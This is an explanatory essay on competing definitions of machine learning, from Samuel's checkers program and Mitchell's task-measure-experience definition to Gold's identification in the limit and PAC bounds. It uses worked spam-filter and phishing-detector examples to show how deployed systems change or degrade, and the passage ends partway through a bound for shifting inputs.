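# Definitions of machine learning and what they imply for systems that keep adapting after deployment

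## Programs that learn, and what can change once they are released

Machine learning is the branch of computer science that deals with programs whose behaviour comes more from data than from rules a programmer writes. Spam filters, speech recognition, chatbots and the control software of many robots depend on it. By the best-known definition, a program learns if its performance at some task improves with experience. Developers usually train and test a program, then release it in a fixed form, so most of the improvement happens before anyone relies on it. Some systems keep changing after release, however, and even a system that does not change can perform much worse a few years later.

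### A mail filter with three weights

A model is the part of a learning program that turns an input into an output, using a formula with adjustable numbers in it. Those numbers are the model's parameters, or weights. Take a small mail filter that checks each message for three features and counts each as 1 if present and 0 if absent: a link that leads somewhere other than its text suggests (f₁), pressing language such as "act today" (f₂), and a greeting that uses the reader's name (f₃). The filter adds these up into a score:

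score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃

Any message that scores above 0.5 goes to the junk folder. A programmer chose the features, the formula and the cut-off. The three weights come from training data, in this case old messages that people have marked as junk (a target of 1) or wanted (a target of 0).

A training step takes one message, compares its score with its target and shifts the weights to narrow the gap. Tom Mitchell (1997), in *Machine Learning*, a standard textbook, gives a rule for doing this in a program that plays checkers, and the rule carries over to mail as it stands:

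new weight = old weight + c × feature × (target − score)

Here c is a small constant, say 0.1, that limits how far any single example can move the weights. Suppose all three weights start at zero and the first message is junk, with a misleading link and urgent language. It scores 0 against a target of 1, so w₁ and w₂ each rise to 0.1, while w₃ stays at 0 because its feature is absent. The second message is an urgent note from a colleague who greets the reader by name and needs a form signed today. It scores 0.1 against a target of 0, which lowers w₂ to 0.09 and w₃ to −0.01. After thousands of such steps, the weights might settle around 0.6, 0.3 and −0.5. A large language model has billions of weights and a far more complex formula, but it is also trained through a great many small corrections.

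### Learning from answers and learning from rewards

The filter is a case of supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the right answer. In Mitchell's medical example, a program had to learn to predict emergency Caesarean sections from 9,714 patient records, each describing a pregnancy with 215 features. One rule it learned assigned a risk of 0.6 to women with no previous vaginal delivery, an abnormal second-trimester ultrasound and a badly positioned baby. Of the women who matched the rule, 26 of 41 in the training records and 12 of 20 in the test records had needed the operation. Developers keep test data separate because a model can do well on its training data just by fitting chance patterns in it. Twenty patients is a small sample, and the test only shows how well the rule works for patients like those in the records.

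In reinforcement learning, a system learns without being given the right answers. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward over time. The policy is the rule that maps what the system has observed to what it does next. A cleaning robot rewarded for the dust it picks up might have a policy of going into another room when its battery is full and returning to the charger when it is low. The robot has to try actions to find out how much reward they bring, and the reward may arrive long after the action that led to it. In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, a survey completed in 1960, Marvin Minsky already recognised an advantage of the method, which is that whoever gives the rewards need not know how to solve the problem, only how to recognise success, failure or relative improvement.

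### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote the first well-known program to improve through its own play. He showed it on television in February 1956 and described it in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959). The program worked out the possible moves and replies, normally at least three moves deep, and scored the positions at the end of each line. It then chose the move with the best outcome, assuming the opponent would always pick the reply worst for the machine.

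The score was a weighted sum, like the mail filter's. It used 16 board features at a time, from a list of 38, and the program set their weights. Samuel did not let the program change one further term, the advantage in pieces, because that term defined the program's goal. He pointed out that if its sign were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, and learning would only make it better at giving its pieces away.

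The program learned without anyone labelling positions as good or bad. It saved the score of the current position and, at its next turn, compared it with a new score based on looking ahead. If the new score was higher, the old one had presumably been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in the position's favour. If the new score was lower, it made the opposite correction. The mail filter corrects errors in the same way, but it uses a human label where this program used a later, better-informed estimate. The program also replaced features that repeatedly proved to be of little use with others from the reserve list.

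For practice, the program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, the program copied Alpha's weights to Beta. After Alpha had lost a set number of times, usually three, the program set Alpha's leading weight to zero, a crude way to get it unstuck.

Samuel's program played extremely poorly in the first seven games of an early series. Some fairly good amateurs who played it during games 15 to 21 called it "tricky but beatable", and by game 28 it was approaching the level of a better-than-average player. Samuel called its learning "quite erratic", and bad moves by an opponent could mislead it. A revised version was much steadier. He claimed that eight or ten hours of machine play could be enough for a program to outplay the person who wrote it. Minsky judged Samuel's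 program the outstanding example of a game-playing program that matched average human ability.

Samuel also tried a second method, in which the program stored positions with their scores and looked them up later. With about 53,000 positions on tape, it played very good openings but a weak middle game. So experience could already change a program in two places, its weights or its store of records.

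A program that changes after every move is hard to measure. To test how well Alpha played at a given point, Samuel switched off its learning and had it play a person or follow games from the checkers literature.

### Train, freeze, replace

Deployment, or release, is the point when people start using a system for its real purpose, outside development and testing. In a frozen system, nothing that shapes its behaviour changes after that point. Freezing the mail filter means setting c to zero and leaving the features and the cut-off unchanged.

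Developers normally freeze a program before releasing it. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, call this practice "train-then-fix" and find it in the best-known successes of reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, trained at length beforehand and played with a fixed policy. Chatbots follow the same pattern. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, a company may collect feedback, train a new version, evaluate it and then release it, but the model users are talking to does not learn from them in the meantime.

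The financial-data company S&P Global (2026) notes that most deployed systems do not update their weights in use, despite a common belief that generative AI learns on the job. Part of the confusion comes from chatbots that seem to remember people. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Anthropic's chatbot Claude does this with a separate database of saved chat information, which the model can consult much as it would an attached file. What the user sees may well change without any change to the model's weights.

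There are good reasons to freeze a model once it is released. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a technical paper on language models, notes that a released model comes with a benchmark report, a review by people who tried to make it misbehave, tests of how it fits with other software, and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. It points out that each of these refers to one specific set of the numbers that make up the model. If those numbers change, the documents describe a model that is no longer in use.

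Replacement also has a drawback. Ordinary retraining can overwrite every weight, so a fault in the new data may affect any of the model's tasks, including ones that nobody meant to change. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) therefore calls for testing the whole retrained system against a frozen record of the old behaviour, and for keeping the old version in case the operator needs to restore it. Performance under this regime tends to follow a sawtooth pattern over the years, declining until somebody retrains the model and then jumping back up.

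Some systems learn from live use, including certain code-completion tools and services that match drivers with passengers. Behdin and colleagues want many more to do so, arguing that a fixed policy wastes feedback it already receives. Keeping c above zero requires choosing its size, and Minsky recognized why that is difficult. Fast learning keeps up with a changing environment but also reacts to noise, while slow learning is reliable but lags behind. He thought the two demands were incompatible and the choice between them was an economic compromise.

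### Three things that can change

After release, a system may change because its operator retrains it or because it stores something new. Its environment may also change, as seasons pass, machine parts wear out, markets move and spammers find new tricks. Its users may change in what they like, need or want the system to do. All three kinds of change can affect how well the system performs, though only the first alters the system itself.

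The mail filter can catch less junk over time even if its weights are frozen at 0.6 for a misleading link, 0.3 for pressing language and −0.5 for a personal greeting. Suppose that at first, 80 of every 100 junk messages contain a misleading link and no personal greeting. They score at least 0.6, and the filter catches them. The other 20 have only pressing language, so they score 0.3 and get through. Then the spammers buy lists of names, and half of those 80 messages now greet the reader personally. The greeting lowers their scores by 0.5, to 0.4 at most, so they get through too. The filter now catches 40 of every 100 junk messages instead of 80.

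Researchers call this kind of change distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it now receives. The reader's preferences can also change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose she used to ignore a shop's newsletters, whose links the filter classifies as misleading because they run through a tracking service. She has since become a customer and wants the newsletters. The same newsletter still scores 0.6 and goes to the same folder, which was correct last month but is now a mistake.

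A line of arithmetic covers both cases. Write x for a combination of features and P(x) for the share of incoming mail that has it. Then

accuracy = the sum, over every x, of P(x) × P(the filter's answer is right, given x)

Freezing the filter fixes the answer it gives for each x, but everything else in that line can still change. The spammers changed the first factor, the mix of mail that arrives, and the reader changed the second when she changed which answer counts as right. Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, make the same division and use "concept drift" for a change in either factor or both.

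They also measured the effect on real web addresses collected between 2016 and 2024, some of them from phishing attacks (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Their most accurate detector was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many simple decision trees, 100 in this case. The table compares a detector trained on 2016 data and not updated afterward with one trained and tested on data from the same year.

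| Year of the addresses | Phishing caught, trained on the same year | Phishing caught, trained on 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 86.3% | 86.3% |
| 2019 | 83.1% | 56.2% |
| 2021 | 78.4% | 65.9% |
| 2024 | not reported | 56.9% |

False alarms also rose, with the 2016 detector wrongly flagging 10.8% of harmless addresses from its own year and 33.4% of those from 2021.

Age explains only part of the decline. The middle column also falls, so the later addresses were harder to classify even for a detector trained on them. Comparing the columns within each row shows a loss associated with the old training data of about 27 percentage points in 2019 and 12 in 2021. The older detector did better on the 2021 data than on the 2019 data, which suggests that some of the difference comes from how the collections were put together, and that a model does not become outdated at a steady rate. The detector caught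 six in seven phishing addresses when it was new but fewer than three in five in the 2024 data, even though its weights had not changed.

The three kinds of change also affect one another. A filter that blocks one trick gives spammers a reason to look for another. In an example from Behdin and colleagues, a recommendation system that keeps suggesting the same sort of video can shift what its viewers want to watch. If the system also learns from their clicks, it and its viewers keep changing each other. Thephrase "it learns" applies equally to a filter that stopped learning years ago and a recommender that adjusted itself this morning. What, then, can anyone predict about a deployed system's behavior from knowing that it is called a learner?

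## Learning as improvement at a task

Under Mitchell's 1997 definition, a program learns when its "performance at tasks in T, as measured by P, improves with experience E". Here T is a class of tasks, P is a performance measure (a number for how well the program does them) and E is the data or interaction it learns from. The claim that a program learns is therefore incomplete until someone specifies all three.

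### Task, measure and experience

Mitchell illustrates the definition with three learning problems.

| Problem | Task (T) | Performance measure (P) | Experience (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Playing checkers | Percentage of games won against opponents | Practice games against itself |
| Handwriting | Recognising and classifying handwritten words in images | Percentage of words classified correctly | A database of handwritten words with the right classifications |
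| Robot driving | Driving on public four-lane highways with vision sensors | Average distance travelled before an error, in the judgement of a human overseer | Camera images and steering commands from a person's driving |

T is a class of tasks because a single performance is little evidence of learning. Each game of checkers is a task, and the program has to do better across games. In his lecture notes *Knowledge-Oriented Machine Learning*, Erik Sandewall (2011) explains a task as something the program does repeatedly, with new input each time. He also counts stored data as part of the program, because in most learning systems the code stays the same and learning changes the data it reads. If "program" meant only the code, the three-weight mail filter could never learn, since its formula stayed the same and only its weights changed.

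How broadly T is defined can determine whether a program has learned. Sandewall describes a program that learns English colour names from examples. It receives three numbers between 0 and 255, for the strength of the red, green and blue light, and returns a word such as "yellow". If it only memorises its examples and answers "don't know" to every other combination, it has learned perfectly when T covers just the training examples, but next to nothing when T covers all 16.8 million or so combinations. Patricia Riddle (1999), in teaching notes on Mitchell's book, points out that the definition also includes very simple systems. A cache, which stores answers to save working them out again, qualifies because it gets faster with experience, and a database qualifies because it gives better answers after its users update the entries.

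Choosing P, the performance measure, is harder than it looks in the table. In his lecture slides, Mitchell instead measures the checkers program by the percentage of games it wins in the world tournament. A program that learns to beat club players could improve by the table's measure but not by this one. The driving measure depends on a person's judgment of what counts as an error, and it counts all errors equally, whether the car drifts over a line or hits a lorry.

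Mitchell's own worry about E is whether the training experience represents what P will measure. A checkers program that trains only by playing itself may never meet positions that a human champion would be very likely to create. He notes that most machine learning theory assumes that training and test examples follow the same distribution. His slides also show ALVINN, Dean Pomerleau's neural network, which steered at 70 miles an hour on highways by turning a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels into one of 30 steering directions between sharp left and sharp right. Driving data can have a similar gap, because a competent driver seldom drifts toward the verge and a recording of competent driving therefore holds few examples of how to get back from it.

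### Improving reliably

In *The Discipline of Machine Learning* (2006), Mitchell restated the definition to require that the system "reliably" improve. A single rise in the score satisfies the 1997 wording, even if it came from luck. If a filter sorts 92 of 100 messages correctly one week and 95 of another 100 the next, the gap could easily be due to chance, because the standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance gap) is about 3.5 percentage points. With 1,000 messages in each week, the standard error falls to about 1.1 points, and chance is a poor explanation for the same three-point rise.

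Besides the measurement, "reliably" seems to apply to the learning itself, since Mitchell now wrote of a type of experience and not just of experience. On that reading, other examples of the same type should help as well. Samuel's first checkers program improved over 28 games, but a run of bad moves by an opponent could have disrupted its learning, so it is doubtful whether other games would have helped as well. Mitchell did not specify how often improvement has to follow, though other researchers had already used probabilities to do so.

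Udo Hahn's entry on machine learning in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* modifies Mitchell's condition by requiring performance to improve as the amount of training experience increases. This describes a trend, so a program that gets better over its first thousand examples and then levels off stops meeting Hahn's condition after the thousandth, even though it has improved with experience over the whole run.

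### One filter, two measures

For example, a mail filter might be tested twice on 1,000 messages, 300 junk and 700 good, and learn from its users' corrections between the tests.

| | First test | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Junk caught, of 300 | 227 | 271 |
| Junk let through | 73 | 29 |
| Good messages blocked, of 700 | 7 | 21 |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 920 (92%) | 950 (95%) |
| Good mail lost | 1% | 3% |

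The filter has learned if the performance measure P is accuracy, but it has become three times as bad if P is the share of good mail it loses. The task, the experience and the weights are the same in both cases.

Accuracy treats the two kinds of mistake as equally serious. Few users would. Someone who thinks a blocked good message is k times as bad as a piece of junk in the inbox could add up the harm like this:

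harm = junk let through + k × good messages blocked

The first test comes to 73 + 7k and the later one to 29 + 21k. The two are equal when 14k = 44, or k is about 3.1. A user who would rather delete four junk messages than lose one real message is therefore worse off after the learning, while a user who would delete at most two is better off. Choosing accuracy as P sets k at 1, even if no one considered that choice.

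A filter could also produce similar figures without learning. If the operator lowers its cut-off score, the filter blocks more junk and more good mail, and its accuracy may well go up. Because the test results look the same either way, only the experience E distinguishes a filter that improved through its users' corrections from one that somebody adjusted by hand.

### Simon's version

In 1983, the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon defined learning without mentioning experience. He described it as changes "that are adaptive" in that they let a system do the same task, or others from the same population, "more efficiently and more effectively the next time" (quoted in Jon Doyle, *On Rationality and Learning*, 1988).

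Simon defines learning as a change inside the system that makes better performance possible, while Mitchell requires only that performance improve with experience. Simon's "population" corresponds to Mitchell's T and usefully covers tasks the system has not met yet, but he has no separate P. Read strictly, his wording requires a gain in both speed and quality, so a filter that became more accurate but slower might not count as learning, though he probably did not mean to exclude it.

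Kocabas (1991), in *A review of learning*, gives a version that also requires the change to be more or less irreversible, so that the learning does not soon disappear. This condition fits people better than software. An operator can restore last week's weights in seconds, but that would not mean the filter had learned nothing during the week. The condition presumably means that the system should not lose the change without outside intervention.

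### Razors, birthdays and weak opponents

The best-known counterexamples to Simon's definition appeared within the year, in Paul Scott's 1983 conference paper *Learning*. Scott argued that the definition includes things nobody would call learning and excludes things everybody would.

If Scott puts a new blade in his razor, he shaves better the next time. This change meets Simon's definition, but it would be absurd to call it learning. Mitchell's definition appears to exclude it by requiring that improvement come from experience (E), since Scott's improvement comes from the blade. But Mitchell does not define experience. Barron, Hebets and colleagues, in *Embracing multiple definitions of learning* (2015), surveyed definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and machine learning. Most of the definitions mentioned experience, but scientists rarely explain what they mean by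 it. Spraining an ankle is an experience that changes how a person walks, but the limp is not learned. Barron and colleagues suggest treating experience as a source of information.

Others have restricted which changes count as learning. Martin Fischler and Oscar Firschein, in a textbook chapter also titled *Learning*, count only changes in a system's "knowledge structure". Jim Davies's *What is Learning?* (2017) requires a change in the information a system holds or in how it processes information. This excludes a sharpened knife and a memory-foam mattress, although the mattress adapts to the sleeper. A warehouse robot that drives straighter because a technician has replaced a worn wheel is a case like Scott's razor. If the robot instead measures the drag of the worn wheel and corrects its steering, it has learned under any of these definitions.

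Scott's second complaint was that the definition leaves out some learning. One of his sentences teaches the reader that he was born on a Tuesday, and it is hard to imagine a task that this would help with. One easy reply under Mitchell's definition is to let T be answering questions about Scott's birth. A reader who had a one-in-seven chance of guessing the day can now get it right every time. But this reply works for any fact, because whatever a system has stored, somebody can think up a task afterwards at which it has improved.

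Scott anticipated the suggestion that acquiring useless facts should not count as learning. A visitor to a strange town might notice the public library, which is of no use until someone asks the visitor for directions to it. If usefulness is the criterion, whether the visitor learned anything by noticing the library depends on whether someone later asks. For knowledge with no foreseeable use, Sandewall proposes setting a special test, much as schools set exams. The test supplies a performance measure P, but for a task that nobody otherwise needed done.

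The third case, Samuel's checkers program, is as much a problem for Mitchell's definition as for Simon's. Scott reports that the program played worse against strong opponents after learning from games with weak ones. But it was also learning to beat the weak ones, and both kinds of game come from the same population.

Invented figures make the difficulty easier to see. Say that practice raises the program's wins against weak players from 60% to 80% and lowers its wins against strong players from 40% to 30%. If s is the share of strong players among its opponents, then

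change in overall win rate = 20 × (1 − s) − 10 × s percentage points

The result is positive as long as fewer than two-thirds of the opponents are strong. With the same weights, the program would therefore count as having learned in a beginners' club and as having deteriorated in a championship. To be a complete measure, "percentage of games won against opponents" must specify who the opponents are.

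Scott tried to explain why the program went wrong by arguing that its weighted sum was really a model of the opponent's play, based on the assumption that the opponent looks ahead and tries to gain pieces. Practice against weak players would then produce a good model of weak play. This is his interpretation of Samuel's paper, and he doubted that many people would find it there on a first reading. If he is right, his explanation is more useful than either verdict on the win rate, because it lets someone predict which opponents will give the program trouble.

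### Definitions without a score

These cases persuaded Scott that a definition should describe what happens inside a learner, regardless of what the learner goes on to achieve. He proposed that "learning is the organization of experience". By this definition, a system learns when it builds a record of its dealings with its environment that it can itself look up and interpret later. In philosophical terms, he described learning as acquiring synthetic a posteriori knowledge, which is knowledge about the world that comes from experience rather than from the rules of inference and facts that a designer supplies.

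Scott's definition usefully distinguishes learning from copying. Simon had asked why machines should learn at all when one program's knowledge can simply be copied to any number of others. Scott answered that copying only spreads knowledge that learning must first create. When Samuel's Beta received Alpha's weights, it played better the next time, so it had learned by Simon's definition but not by Scott's, because it had organised no experience of its own.

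The drawback is that such learning is hard to check. Anyone can count blocked messages, but to show that a network with billions of weights holds a record it can interpret, someone has to look inside the network and know what to look for. Barron and colleagues note the same limitation in psychology and neuroscience, where only people who can identify and measure a mechanism can use a definition based on it.

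In 1986, the machine learning researcher Ryszard Michalski gave a definition similar to Scott's, describing learning as "constructing or modifying representations of what is being experienced". Michalski (1993), in *Inferential Theory of Learning as a Conceptual Basis for Multistrategy Learning*, grants that the traditional idea of learning as improvement is appealingly simple but says it gives few clues about how to build a system that learns.

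Doyle called Michalski's 1986 definition "profoundly mistaken" because it would count memorising the shape of the 20,000th leaf one sees as learning. In Doyle's view, such memorising wastes resources and clogs the memory. This objection is not convincing as a point about the word "learning", since most people would agree that somebody who had memorised the leaf had learned its shape, even if they saw no use in it. The objection is more convincing as a point about design, because the definition alone gives designers no reason to limit what a system stores.

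Michalski himself later gave way on this point. By 1993 he was describing learning as a process guided by a goal, because a learner with some background knowledge could otherwise draw inferences without end. The goal determines which results are good enough to keep, so his later version includes something very like the performance measure P.

Minsky, also in 1986, built usefulness into his definition of learning as "making useful changes in the workings of our minds". The definition has no task, measure or experience in it, so a cup of coffee or a rest could count as learning. Davies accepts both as decent examples of learning that lack only experience, which may point to a problem with his own definition. The word "useful" also raises the issue of the visitor and the library again. Doyle thought Simon's and Minsky's definitions were both good but too imprecise to argue about productively.

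His own proposal replaces "useful" with "rational". An agent learns when it interprets its experience by making rational changes to its mental state or to the way it operates. Doyle takes "rational" from decision theory, where it means choosing the action with the highest expected utility. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability the agent gives it, and adds up the results. For the question of whether to store a fact, the simplest version of the sum is

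store the fact if p × b > c

where p is the chance of needing it, b is the benefit of having it to hand and c is the cost of keeping it and searching past it. The leaf fails this test. The key to a coded message passes, even where the key follows logically from what the agent already knows, because working it out takes so much computation. Doyle counts finding the key as real learning.

Doyle acknowledged that it is difficult to judge whether a change is an improvement. A change that helps in the short run may do harm in the long run, so the judgment depends on the time frame. It also depends on the agent's goals. Penelope, whose suitors were demanding that she admit Ulysses was dead, slowed her weaving, and getting faster would have been irrational. Preferences also conflict. Scientists say they want theories that are simple, general and powerful, but they usually have to give up some of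 one to get more of another.

A more basic problem for machines is that the definition needs an agent with preferences, and it is not obvious that a mail filter has any. Standard methods of learning a concept from examples generalise in the same way whatever the agent wants, so Doyle has to class them as not rational. He allows that designers may be rational to install such a method if it serves their purposes. But then the rationality depends on the designers' purposes, which Mitchell's P at least requires them to write down.

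Definitions that require learning to be beneficial do not easily cover people who learn the wrong thing. Someone who believes a lie has learned something false. A person with post-traumatic stress who dives under the table at the sound of a helicopter has learned a habit that does harm in peacetime. Davies counts these cases as learning by requiring only that the change have the purpose of improving future action. He argues that digestion has the purpose of nourishing the body even when someone digests poison. He lists four features of learning: a change in information, that purpose of improving future action, a response to experience, and a system that makes the change itself. The more of these features an event has, the better an example of learning it is. This definition is flexible, but someone still has to establish a given system's purpose.

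The definitions disagree on Scott's cases as follows.

| Definition | New razor blade | Born on a Tuesday | Samuel's program after weak opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon | Learning | Not learning | Depends on the next opponents |
| Mitchell | Not learning, if a new blade is not experience | Learning, if T includes the question | Depends on T and P |
| Scott | Not learning | Learning | Learning |
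| Michalski (1986) | Not learning | Learning | Learning |
| Minsky | Not learning | Learning, if the fact is ever useful | Depends on what is useful |
| Doyle | Not learning | Learning, if the fact is worth keeping | Depends on the agent's preferences |

Barron and colleagues think most definitions of learning in use share one broad idea, that a system processes new information and updates its own properties in a structured way. They do not choose among these definitions, which differ because each field detects learning differently. Researchers usually cannot observe the processing directly, so they look for a change in behaviour, and some, including Mitchell, define learning as that change. Barron and colleagues regard the change as evidence of learning, not learning itself, and they advise scholars to state which sense they are using. That advice is sensible for anyone comparing work across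 fields. It is less help to two people who disagree about whether a particular filter has learned, because the broad idea excludes so little. For example, a database that accepts a correction also updates its properties with new information.

### What somebody still has to decide

The advantage of Mitchell's definition is that two people who agree on T, P and E can test whether a program has learned. Slides for the University of Washington's *Ling/CSE 472*, a course in computational linguistics, quote his remark that a learning problem is well defined once someone has fully specified the three. The slides also include questions about how the task relates to the world, why anyone cares about it, how well the dataset models it, and what happens on deployment. A specification can be complete without addressing any of these. The filter's learning problem is equally well defined whether P is accuracy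 or good mail lost, and the definition doesn't favour either measure. Sandewall observes that a measure may be fairly easy to define for a single task but becomes harder to define once the same knowledge serves many.

Somebody also has to choose which two moments to compare, and what to hold fixed between them. This matters a great deal when the environment is changing. Think of the phishing detectors trained on 2016 and 2019 web addresses as one detector that its operator retrained in between. Its catch rate fell from 86.3% to 83.1%, so on a plain before-and-after comparison it did not learn. But the old version, left alone, would have caught only 56.2% in 2019. The fall splits into two parts:

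new version in 2019 − old version in 2016 = (new in 2019 − old in 2019) + (old in 2019 − old in 2016)

−3.2 = 26.9 − 30.1

The first bracket is the gain from retraining, and the second is the loss from changes in the data. Mitchell's phrase "improves with experience" could refer to the left-hand side or to the first bracket. The first bracket is the better guide to whether the retraining was worth doing, but measuring it requires testing a copy of the old version on the new data. A user who wants to know how many attacks will get through needs only the 83.1%.

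One definition from control engineering, given in *Models of Learning Systems* (1978), suits such cases. Under this definition, a system learns if it keeps responding acceptably, by some performance criterion, while its environment or its own structure changes. The retrained detector might meet this definition even though its score fell, depending on what rate its users find acceptable.

Mitchell's definition places no condition on anything outside the task T. A driving program may travel further between errors while burning more fuel or frightening its passengers. A filter may learn facts about its users, as Scott's visitor learned where the library was, and no test of mail sorting would reveal it. Even within the task, a percentage doesn't show who is harmed by the mistakes. The later filter blocked 14 more good messages than the earlier one. If all 14 came from the same hospital, its accuracy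 would still be 95% and the share of good mail lost would still be 3%.

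## Definitions that come with a guarantee

By Mitchell's definition, a program whose performance reliably rises from 92% to 92.1% has learned, even if the improvement takes ten years. Learning theorists usually want a definition that states how well a learner must end up performing, and they prove theorems about which learners meet that standard and how much data they need. Every such theorem assumes something about where the data come from, and that assumption may stop holding once people use the system.

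### Settling on the right answer

In 1967, Mark Gold defined learning as identification in the limit. He was partly thinking of children, who hear many correct sentences, are seldom told that a sentence is wrong, and still learn a grammar. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, restate his model as a game. An opponent secretly picks one language from a list that the learner also has, where a language is a set of strings. The opponent then reveals the strings of that language one at a time, in any order, as long as each one appears eventually. After every string, the learner guesses which language the opponent picked, but is never told whether the guess was right. The learner has identified the language in the limit if all its guesses are right from some point on.

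The simplest example has two languages on the list, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. A learner can guess "even" until a string of odd length turns up, then switch to "all" for good. This works whichever language the opponent chose. But even after a million strings of even length, the learner can't tell whether it has finished, because the next string may have odd length. A developer who wants to freeze a system once it has learned has the same problem.

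Gold also proved that identification is impossible for many simple families of languages. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, illustrate why with sets of integers. The possible answers are the set of all integers and, for each integer, the set that leaves out only that one. Suppose the opponent lists 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on but skips 7. The learner eventually has to guess "all but 7", since that may be the answer. The opponent then reveals 7 and starts skipping a number that has not come up yet, say 50, until the learner guesses "all but 50". If this goes on forever, every integer appears, so the right answer was "all", but the learner has guessed something else infinitely often.

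In 1980, Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success. Each language on the list must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its strings. If another language on the list lies entirely within the first, it must lack at least one of those strings. The set of all integers has no tell-tale here, because any finite set of integers also fits inside a set on the list that is missing just one integer.

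Charikar and his coauthors have since relaxed the requirements by letting the learner make several guesses at once and counting it as successful if one of them is right. Two guesses, "all" and "all but the first number not yet seen", are enough when the list of possible sets contains the integers and every set with one integer missing. They are no longer enough if the list also includes every set with two integers missing. According to *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (2026), Peng and colleagues instead give the learner the steps a machine takes in accepting each string, which makes languages identifiable at every level of the Chomsky hierarchy, the standard ranking of grammars by complexity.

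Kleinberg and Mullainathan change the task so that the learner only has to produce new strings that belong to the language. They prove that this is possible for every list of infinite languages that can be numbered one, two, three and so on. A system can therefore reach a point where all its output is correct without working out which language it is producing, though it may draw its strings from an ever narrower part of that language.

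Gold's definition allows a system to keep learning after release, but it requires the target to stay the same forever. The learner in the two-language example would adjust if the language grew from even strings to all strings, since the first odd string would make it switch. If the language later shrank back to even strings, the learner would keep guessing "all" and be wrong from then on.

### Probably approximately correct

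In *A Theory of the Learnable*, Valiant (1984) has examples drawn at random instead of chosen by an opponent, and no longer requires the learner to be perfect. The examples come from a fixed probability distribution, which can be any distribution and which the learner need not know. With high probability, the learner must find a rule that makes few mistakes on further examples from the same distribution. It must also do so in feasible computing time, meaning time that grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. Researchers now call this probably approximately correct (PAC) learning.

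Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn of marbles. Someone draws marbles at random and wants to be 99% sure that the types still unseen make up less than 1% of the urn. If there are S types, 200 × (S + ln 100) draws are enough, which is about 2,900 for ten types. This holds whether the types are equally common or one type accounts for nearly all the marbles. The sample may miss a rare type, but that matters little because the type makes up so little of the urn. The same distribution determines both what the learner sees and how much each mistake matters.

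The best-known PAC bound applies to a learner that chooses from a finite set of rules, H, one of which is always right. The learner picks any rule that fits all m of its training examples. Its error will be at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of rules. The proof is short. A rule with an error above ε fits m random examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the bound.

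Take a robot in a parcel depot that has to decide which parcels are fragile. Its rule has 20 yes-or-no settings, so it chooses from 2^20 rules, or about a million. Its developers want an error of at most 5% and are willing to accept a 1% chance of missing that target:

m ≥ (13.86 + 4.61) / 0.05 = 369.4

The robot therefore needs 370 examples. With 40 settings, which give about a trillion rules, it would need 647. The bound is less useful for large neural networks. A model with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, would need roughly 220 billion examples for the same guarantee under this formula. Such models often do well with far less data, but this bound can't explain why.

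Doyle complained that Valiant's formulation begins after someone has already made most of the interesting choices, such as where to look for evidence, which differences in it to treat as noise and when to stop collecting it. For a deployed system, the source of the evidence matters most, because the guarantee covers only inputs from that source.

Valiant acknowledged this limit. He imagined a robot that teaches other robots to recognise elephants by exclaiming "elephant" whenever one appears. Afterwards the robots will agree about nearly all the animals they normally meet, but they may disagree about "unnatural inputs". Valiant considered this disagreement irrelevant, but it matters once such inputs become common.

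Suppose the parcel robot's rule is wrong about every parcel wrapped in shiny film and right about all others. Film-wrapped parcels make up 5% of the total, so the rule just meets the target. Then a large customer changes its packaging, and the share of film-wrapped parcels rises to 40%.

error before = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0 = 5%

error after = 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0 = 40%

The rule has not changed, and the theorem still holds for the old mix of parcels. However, this example assumes the largest error the bound allows. A random sample of 370 parcels would normally include about 18 wrapped in film, and a rule that got all of them wrong would not have fitted the data. A rarer kind of parcel is a more realistic danger. If one parcel in a thousand is wrapped in film, there is a 69% chance that the training examples include none. The rule could then have an error of 0.1% at release, a fiftieth of the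 target, and its error could still rise to 40% after the change.

### A bound for changing inputs

Can a developer put a limit on the damage before it happens? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a bound for a rule h that was trained on old data and now faces new data:

error_new(h) ≤ error_old(h) + ½ d(old, new) + λ

In words, the new error is at most the old error, plus a measure of how far the inputs have shifted, plus an error term for the best single rule across both sets of conditions. Any two rules the learner could have chosen disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The largest difference between those fractions, over all pairs of rules, is ½ d. The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of old and new errors that any one rule can achieve. If λ is large, no rule does well under both sets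 of conditions, and training on the old data alone can't be expected to work.

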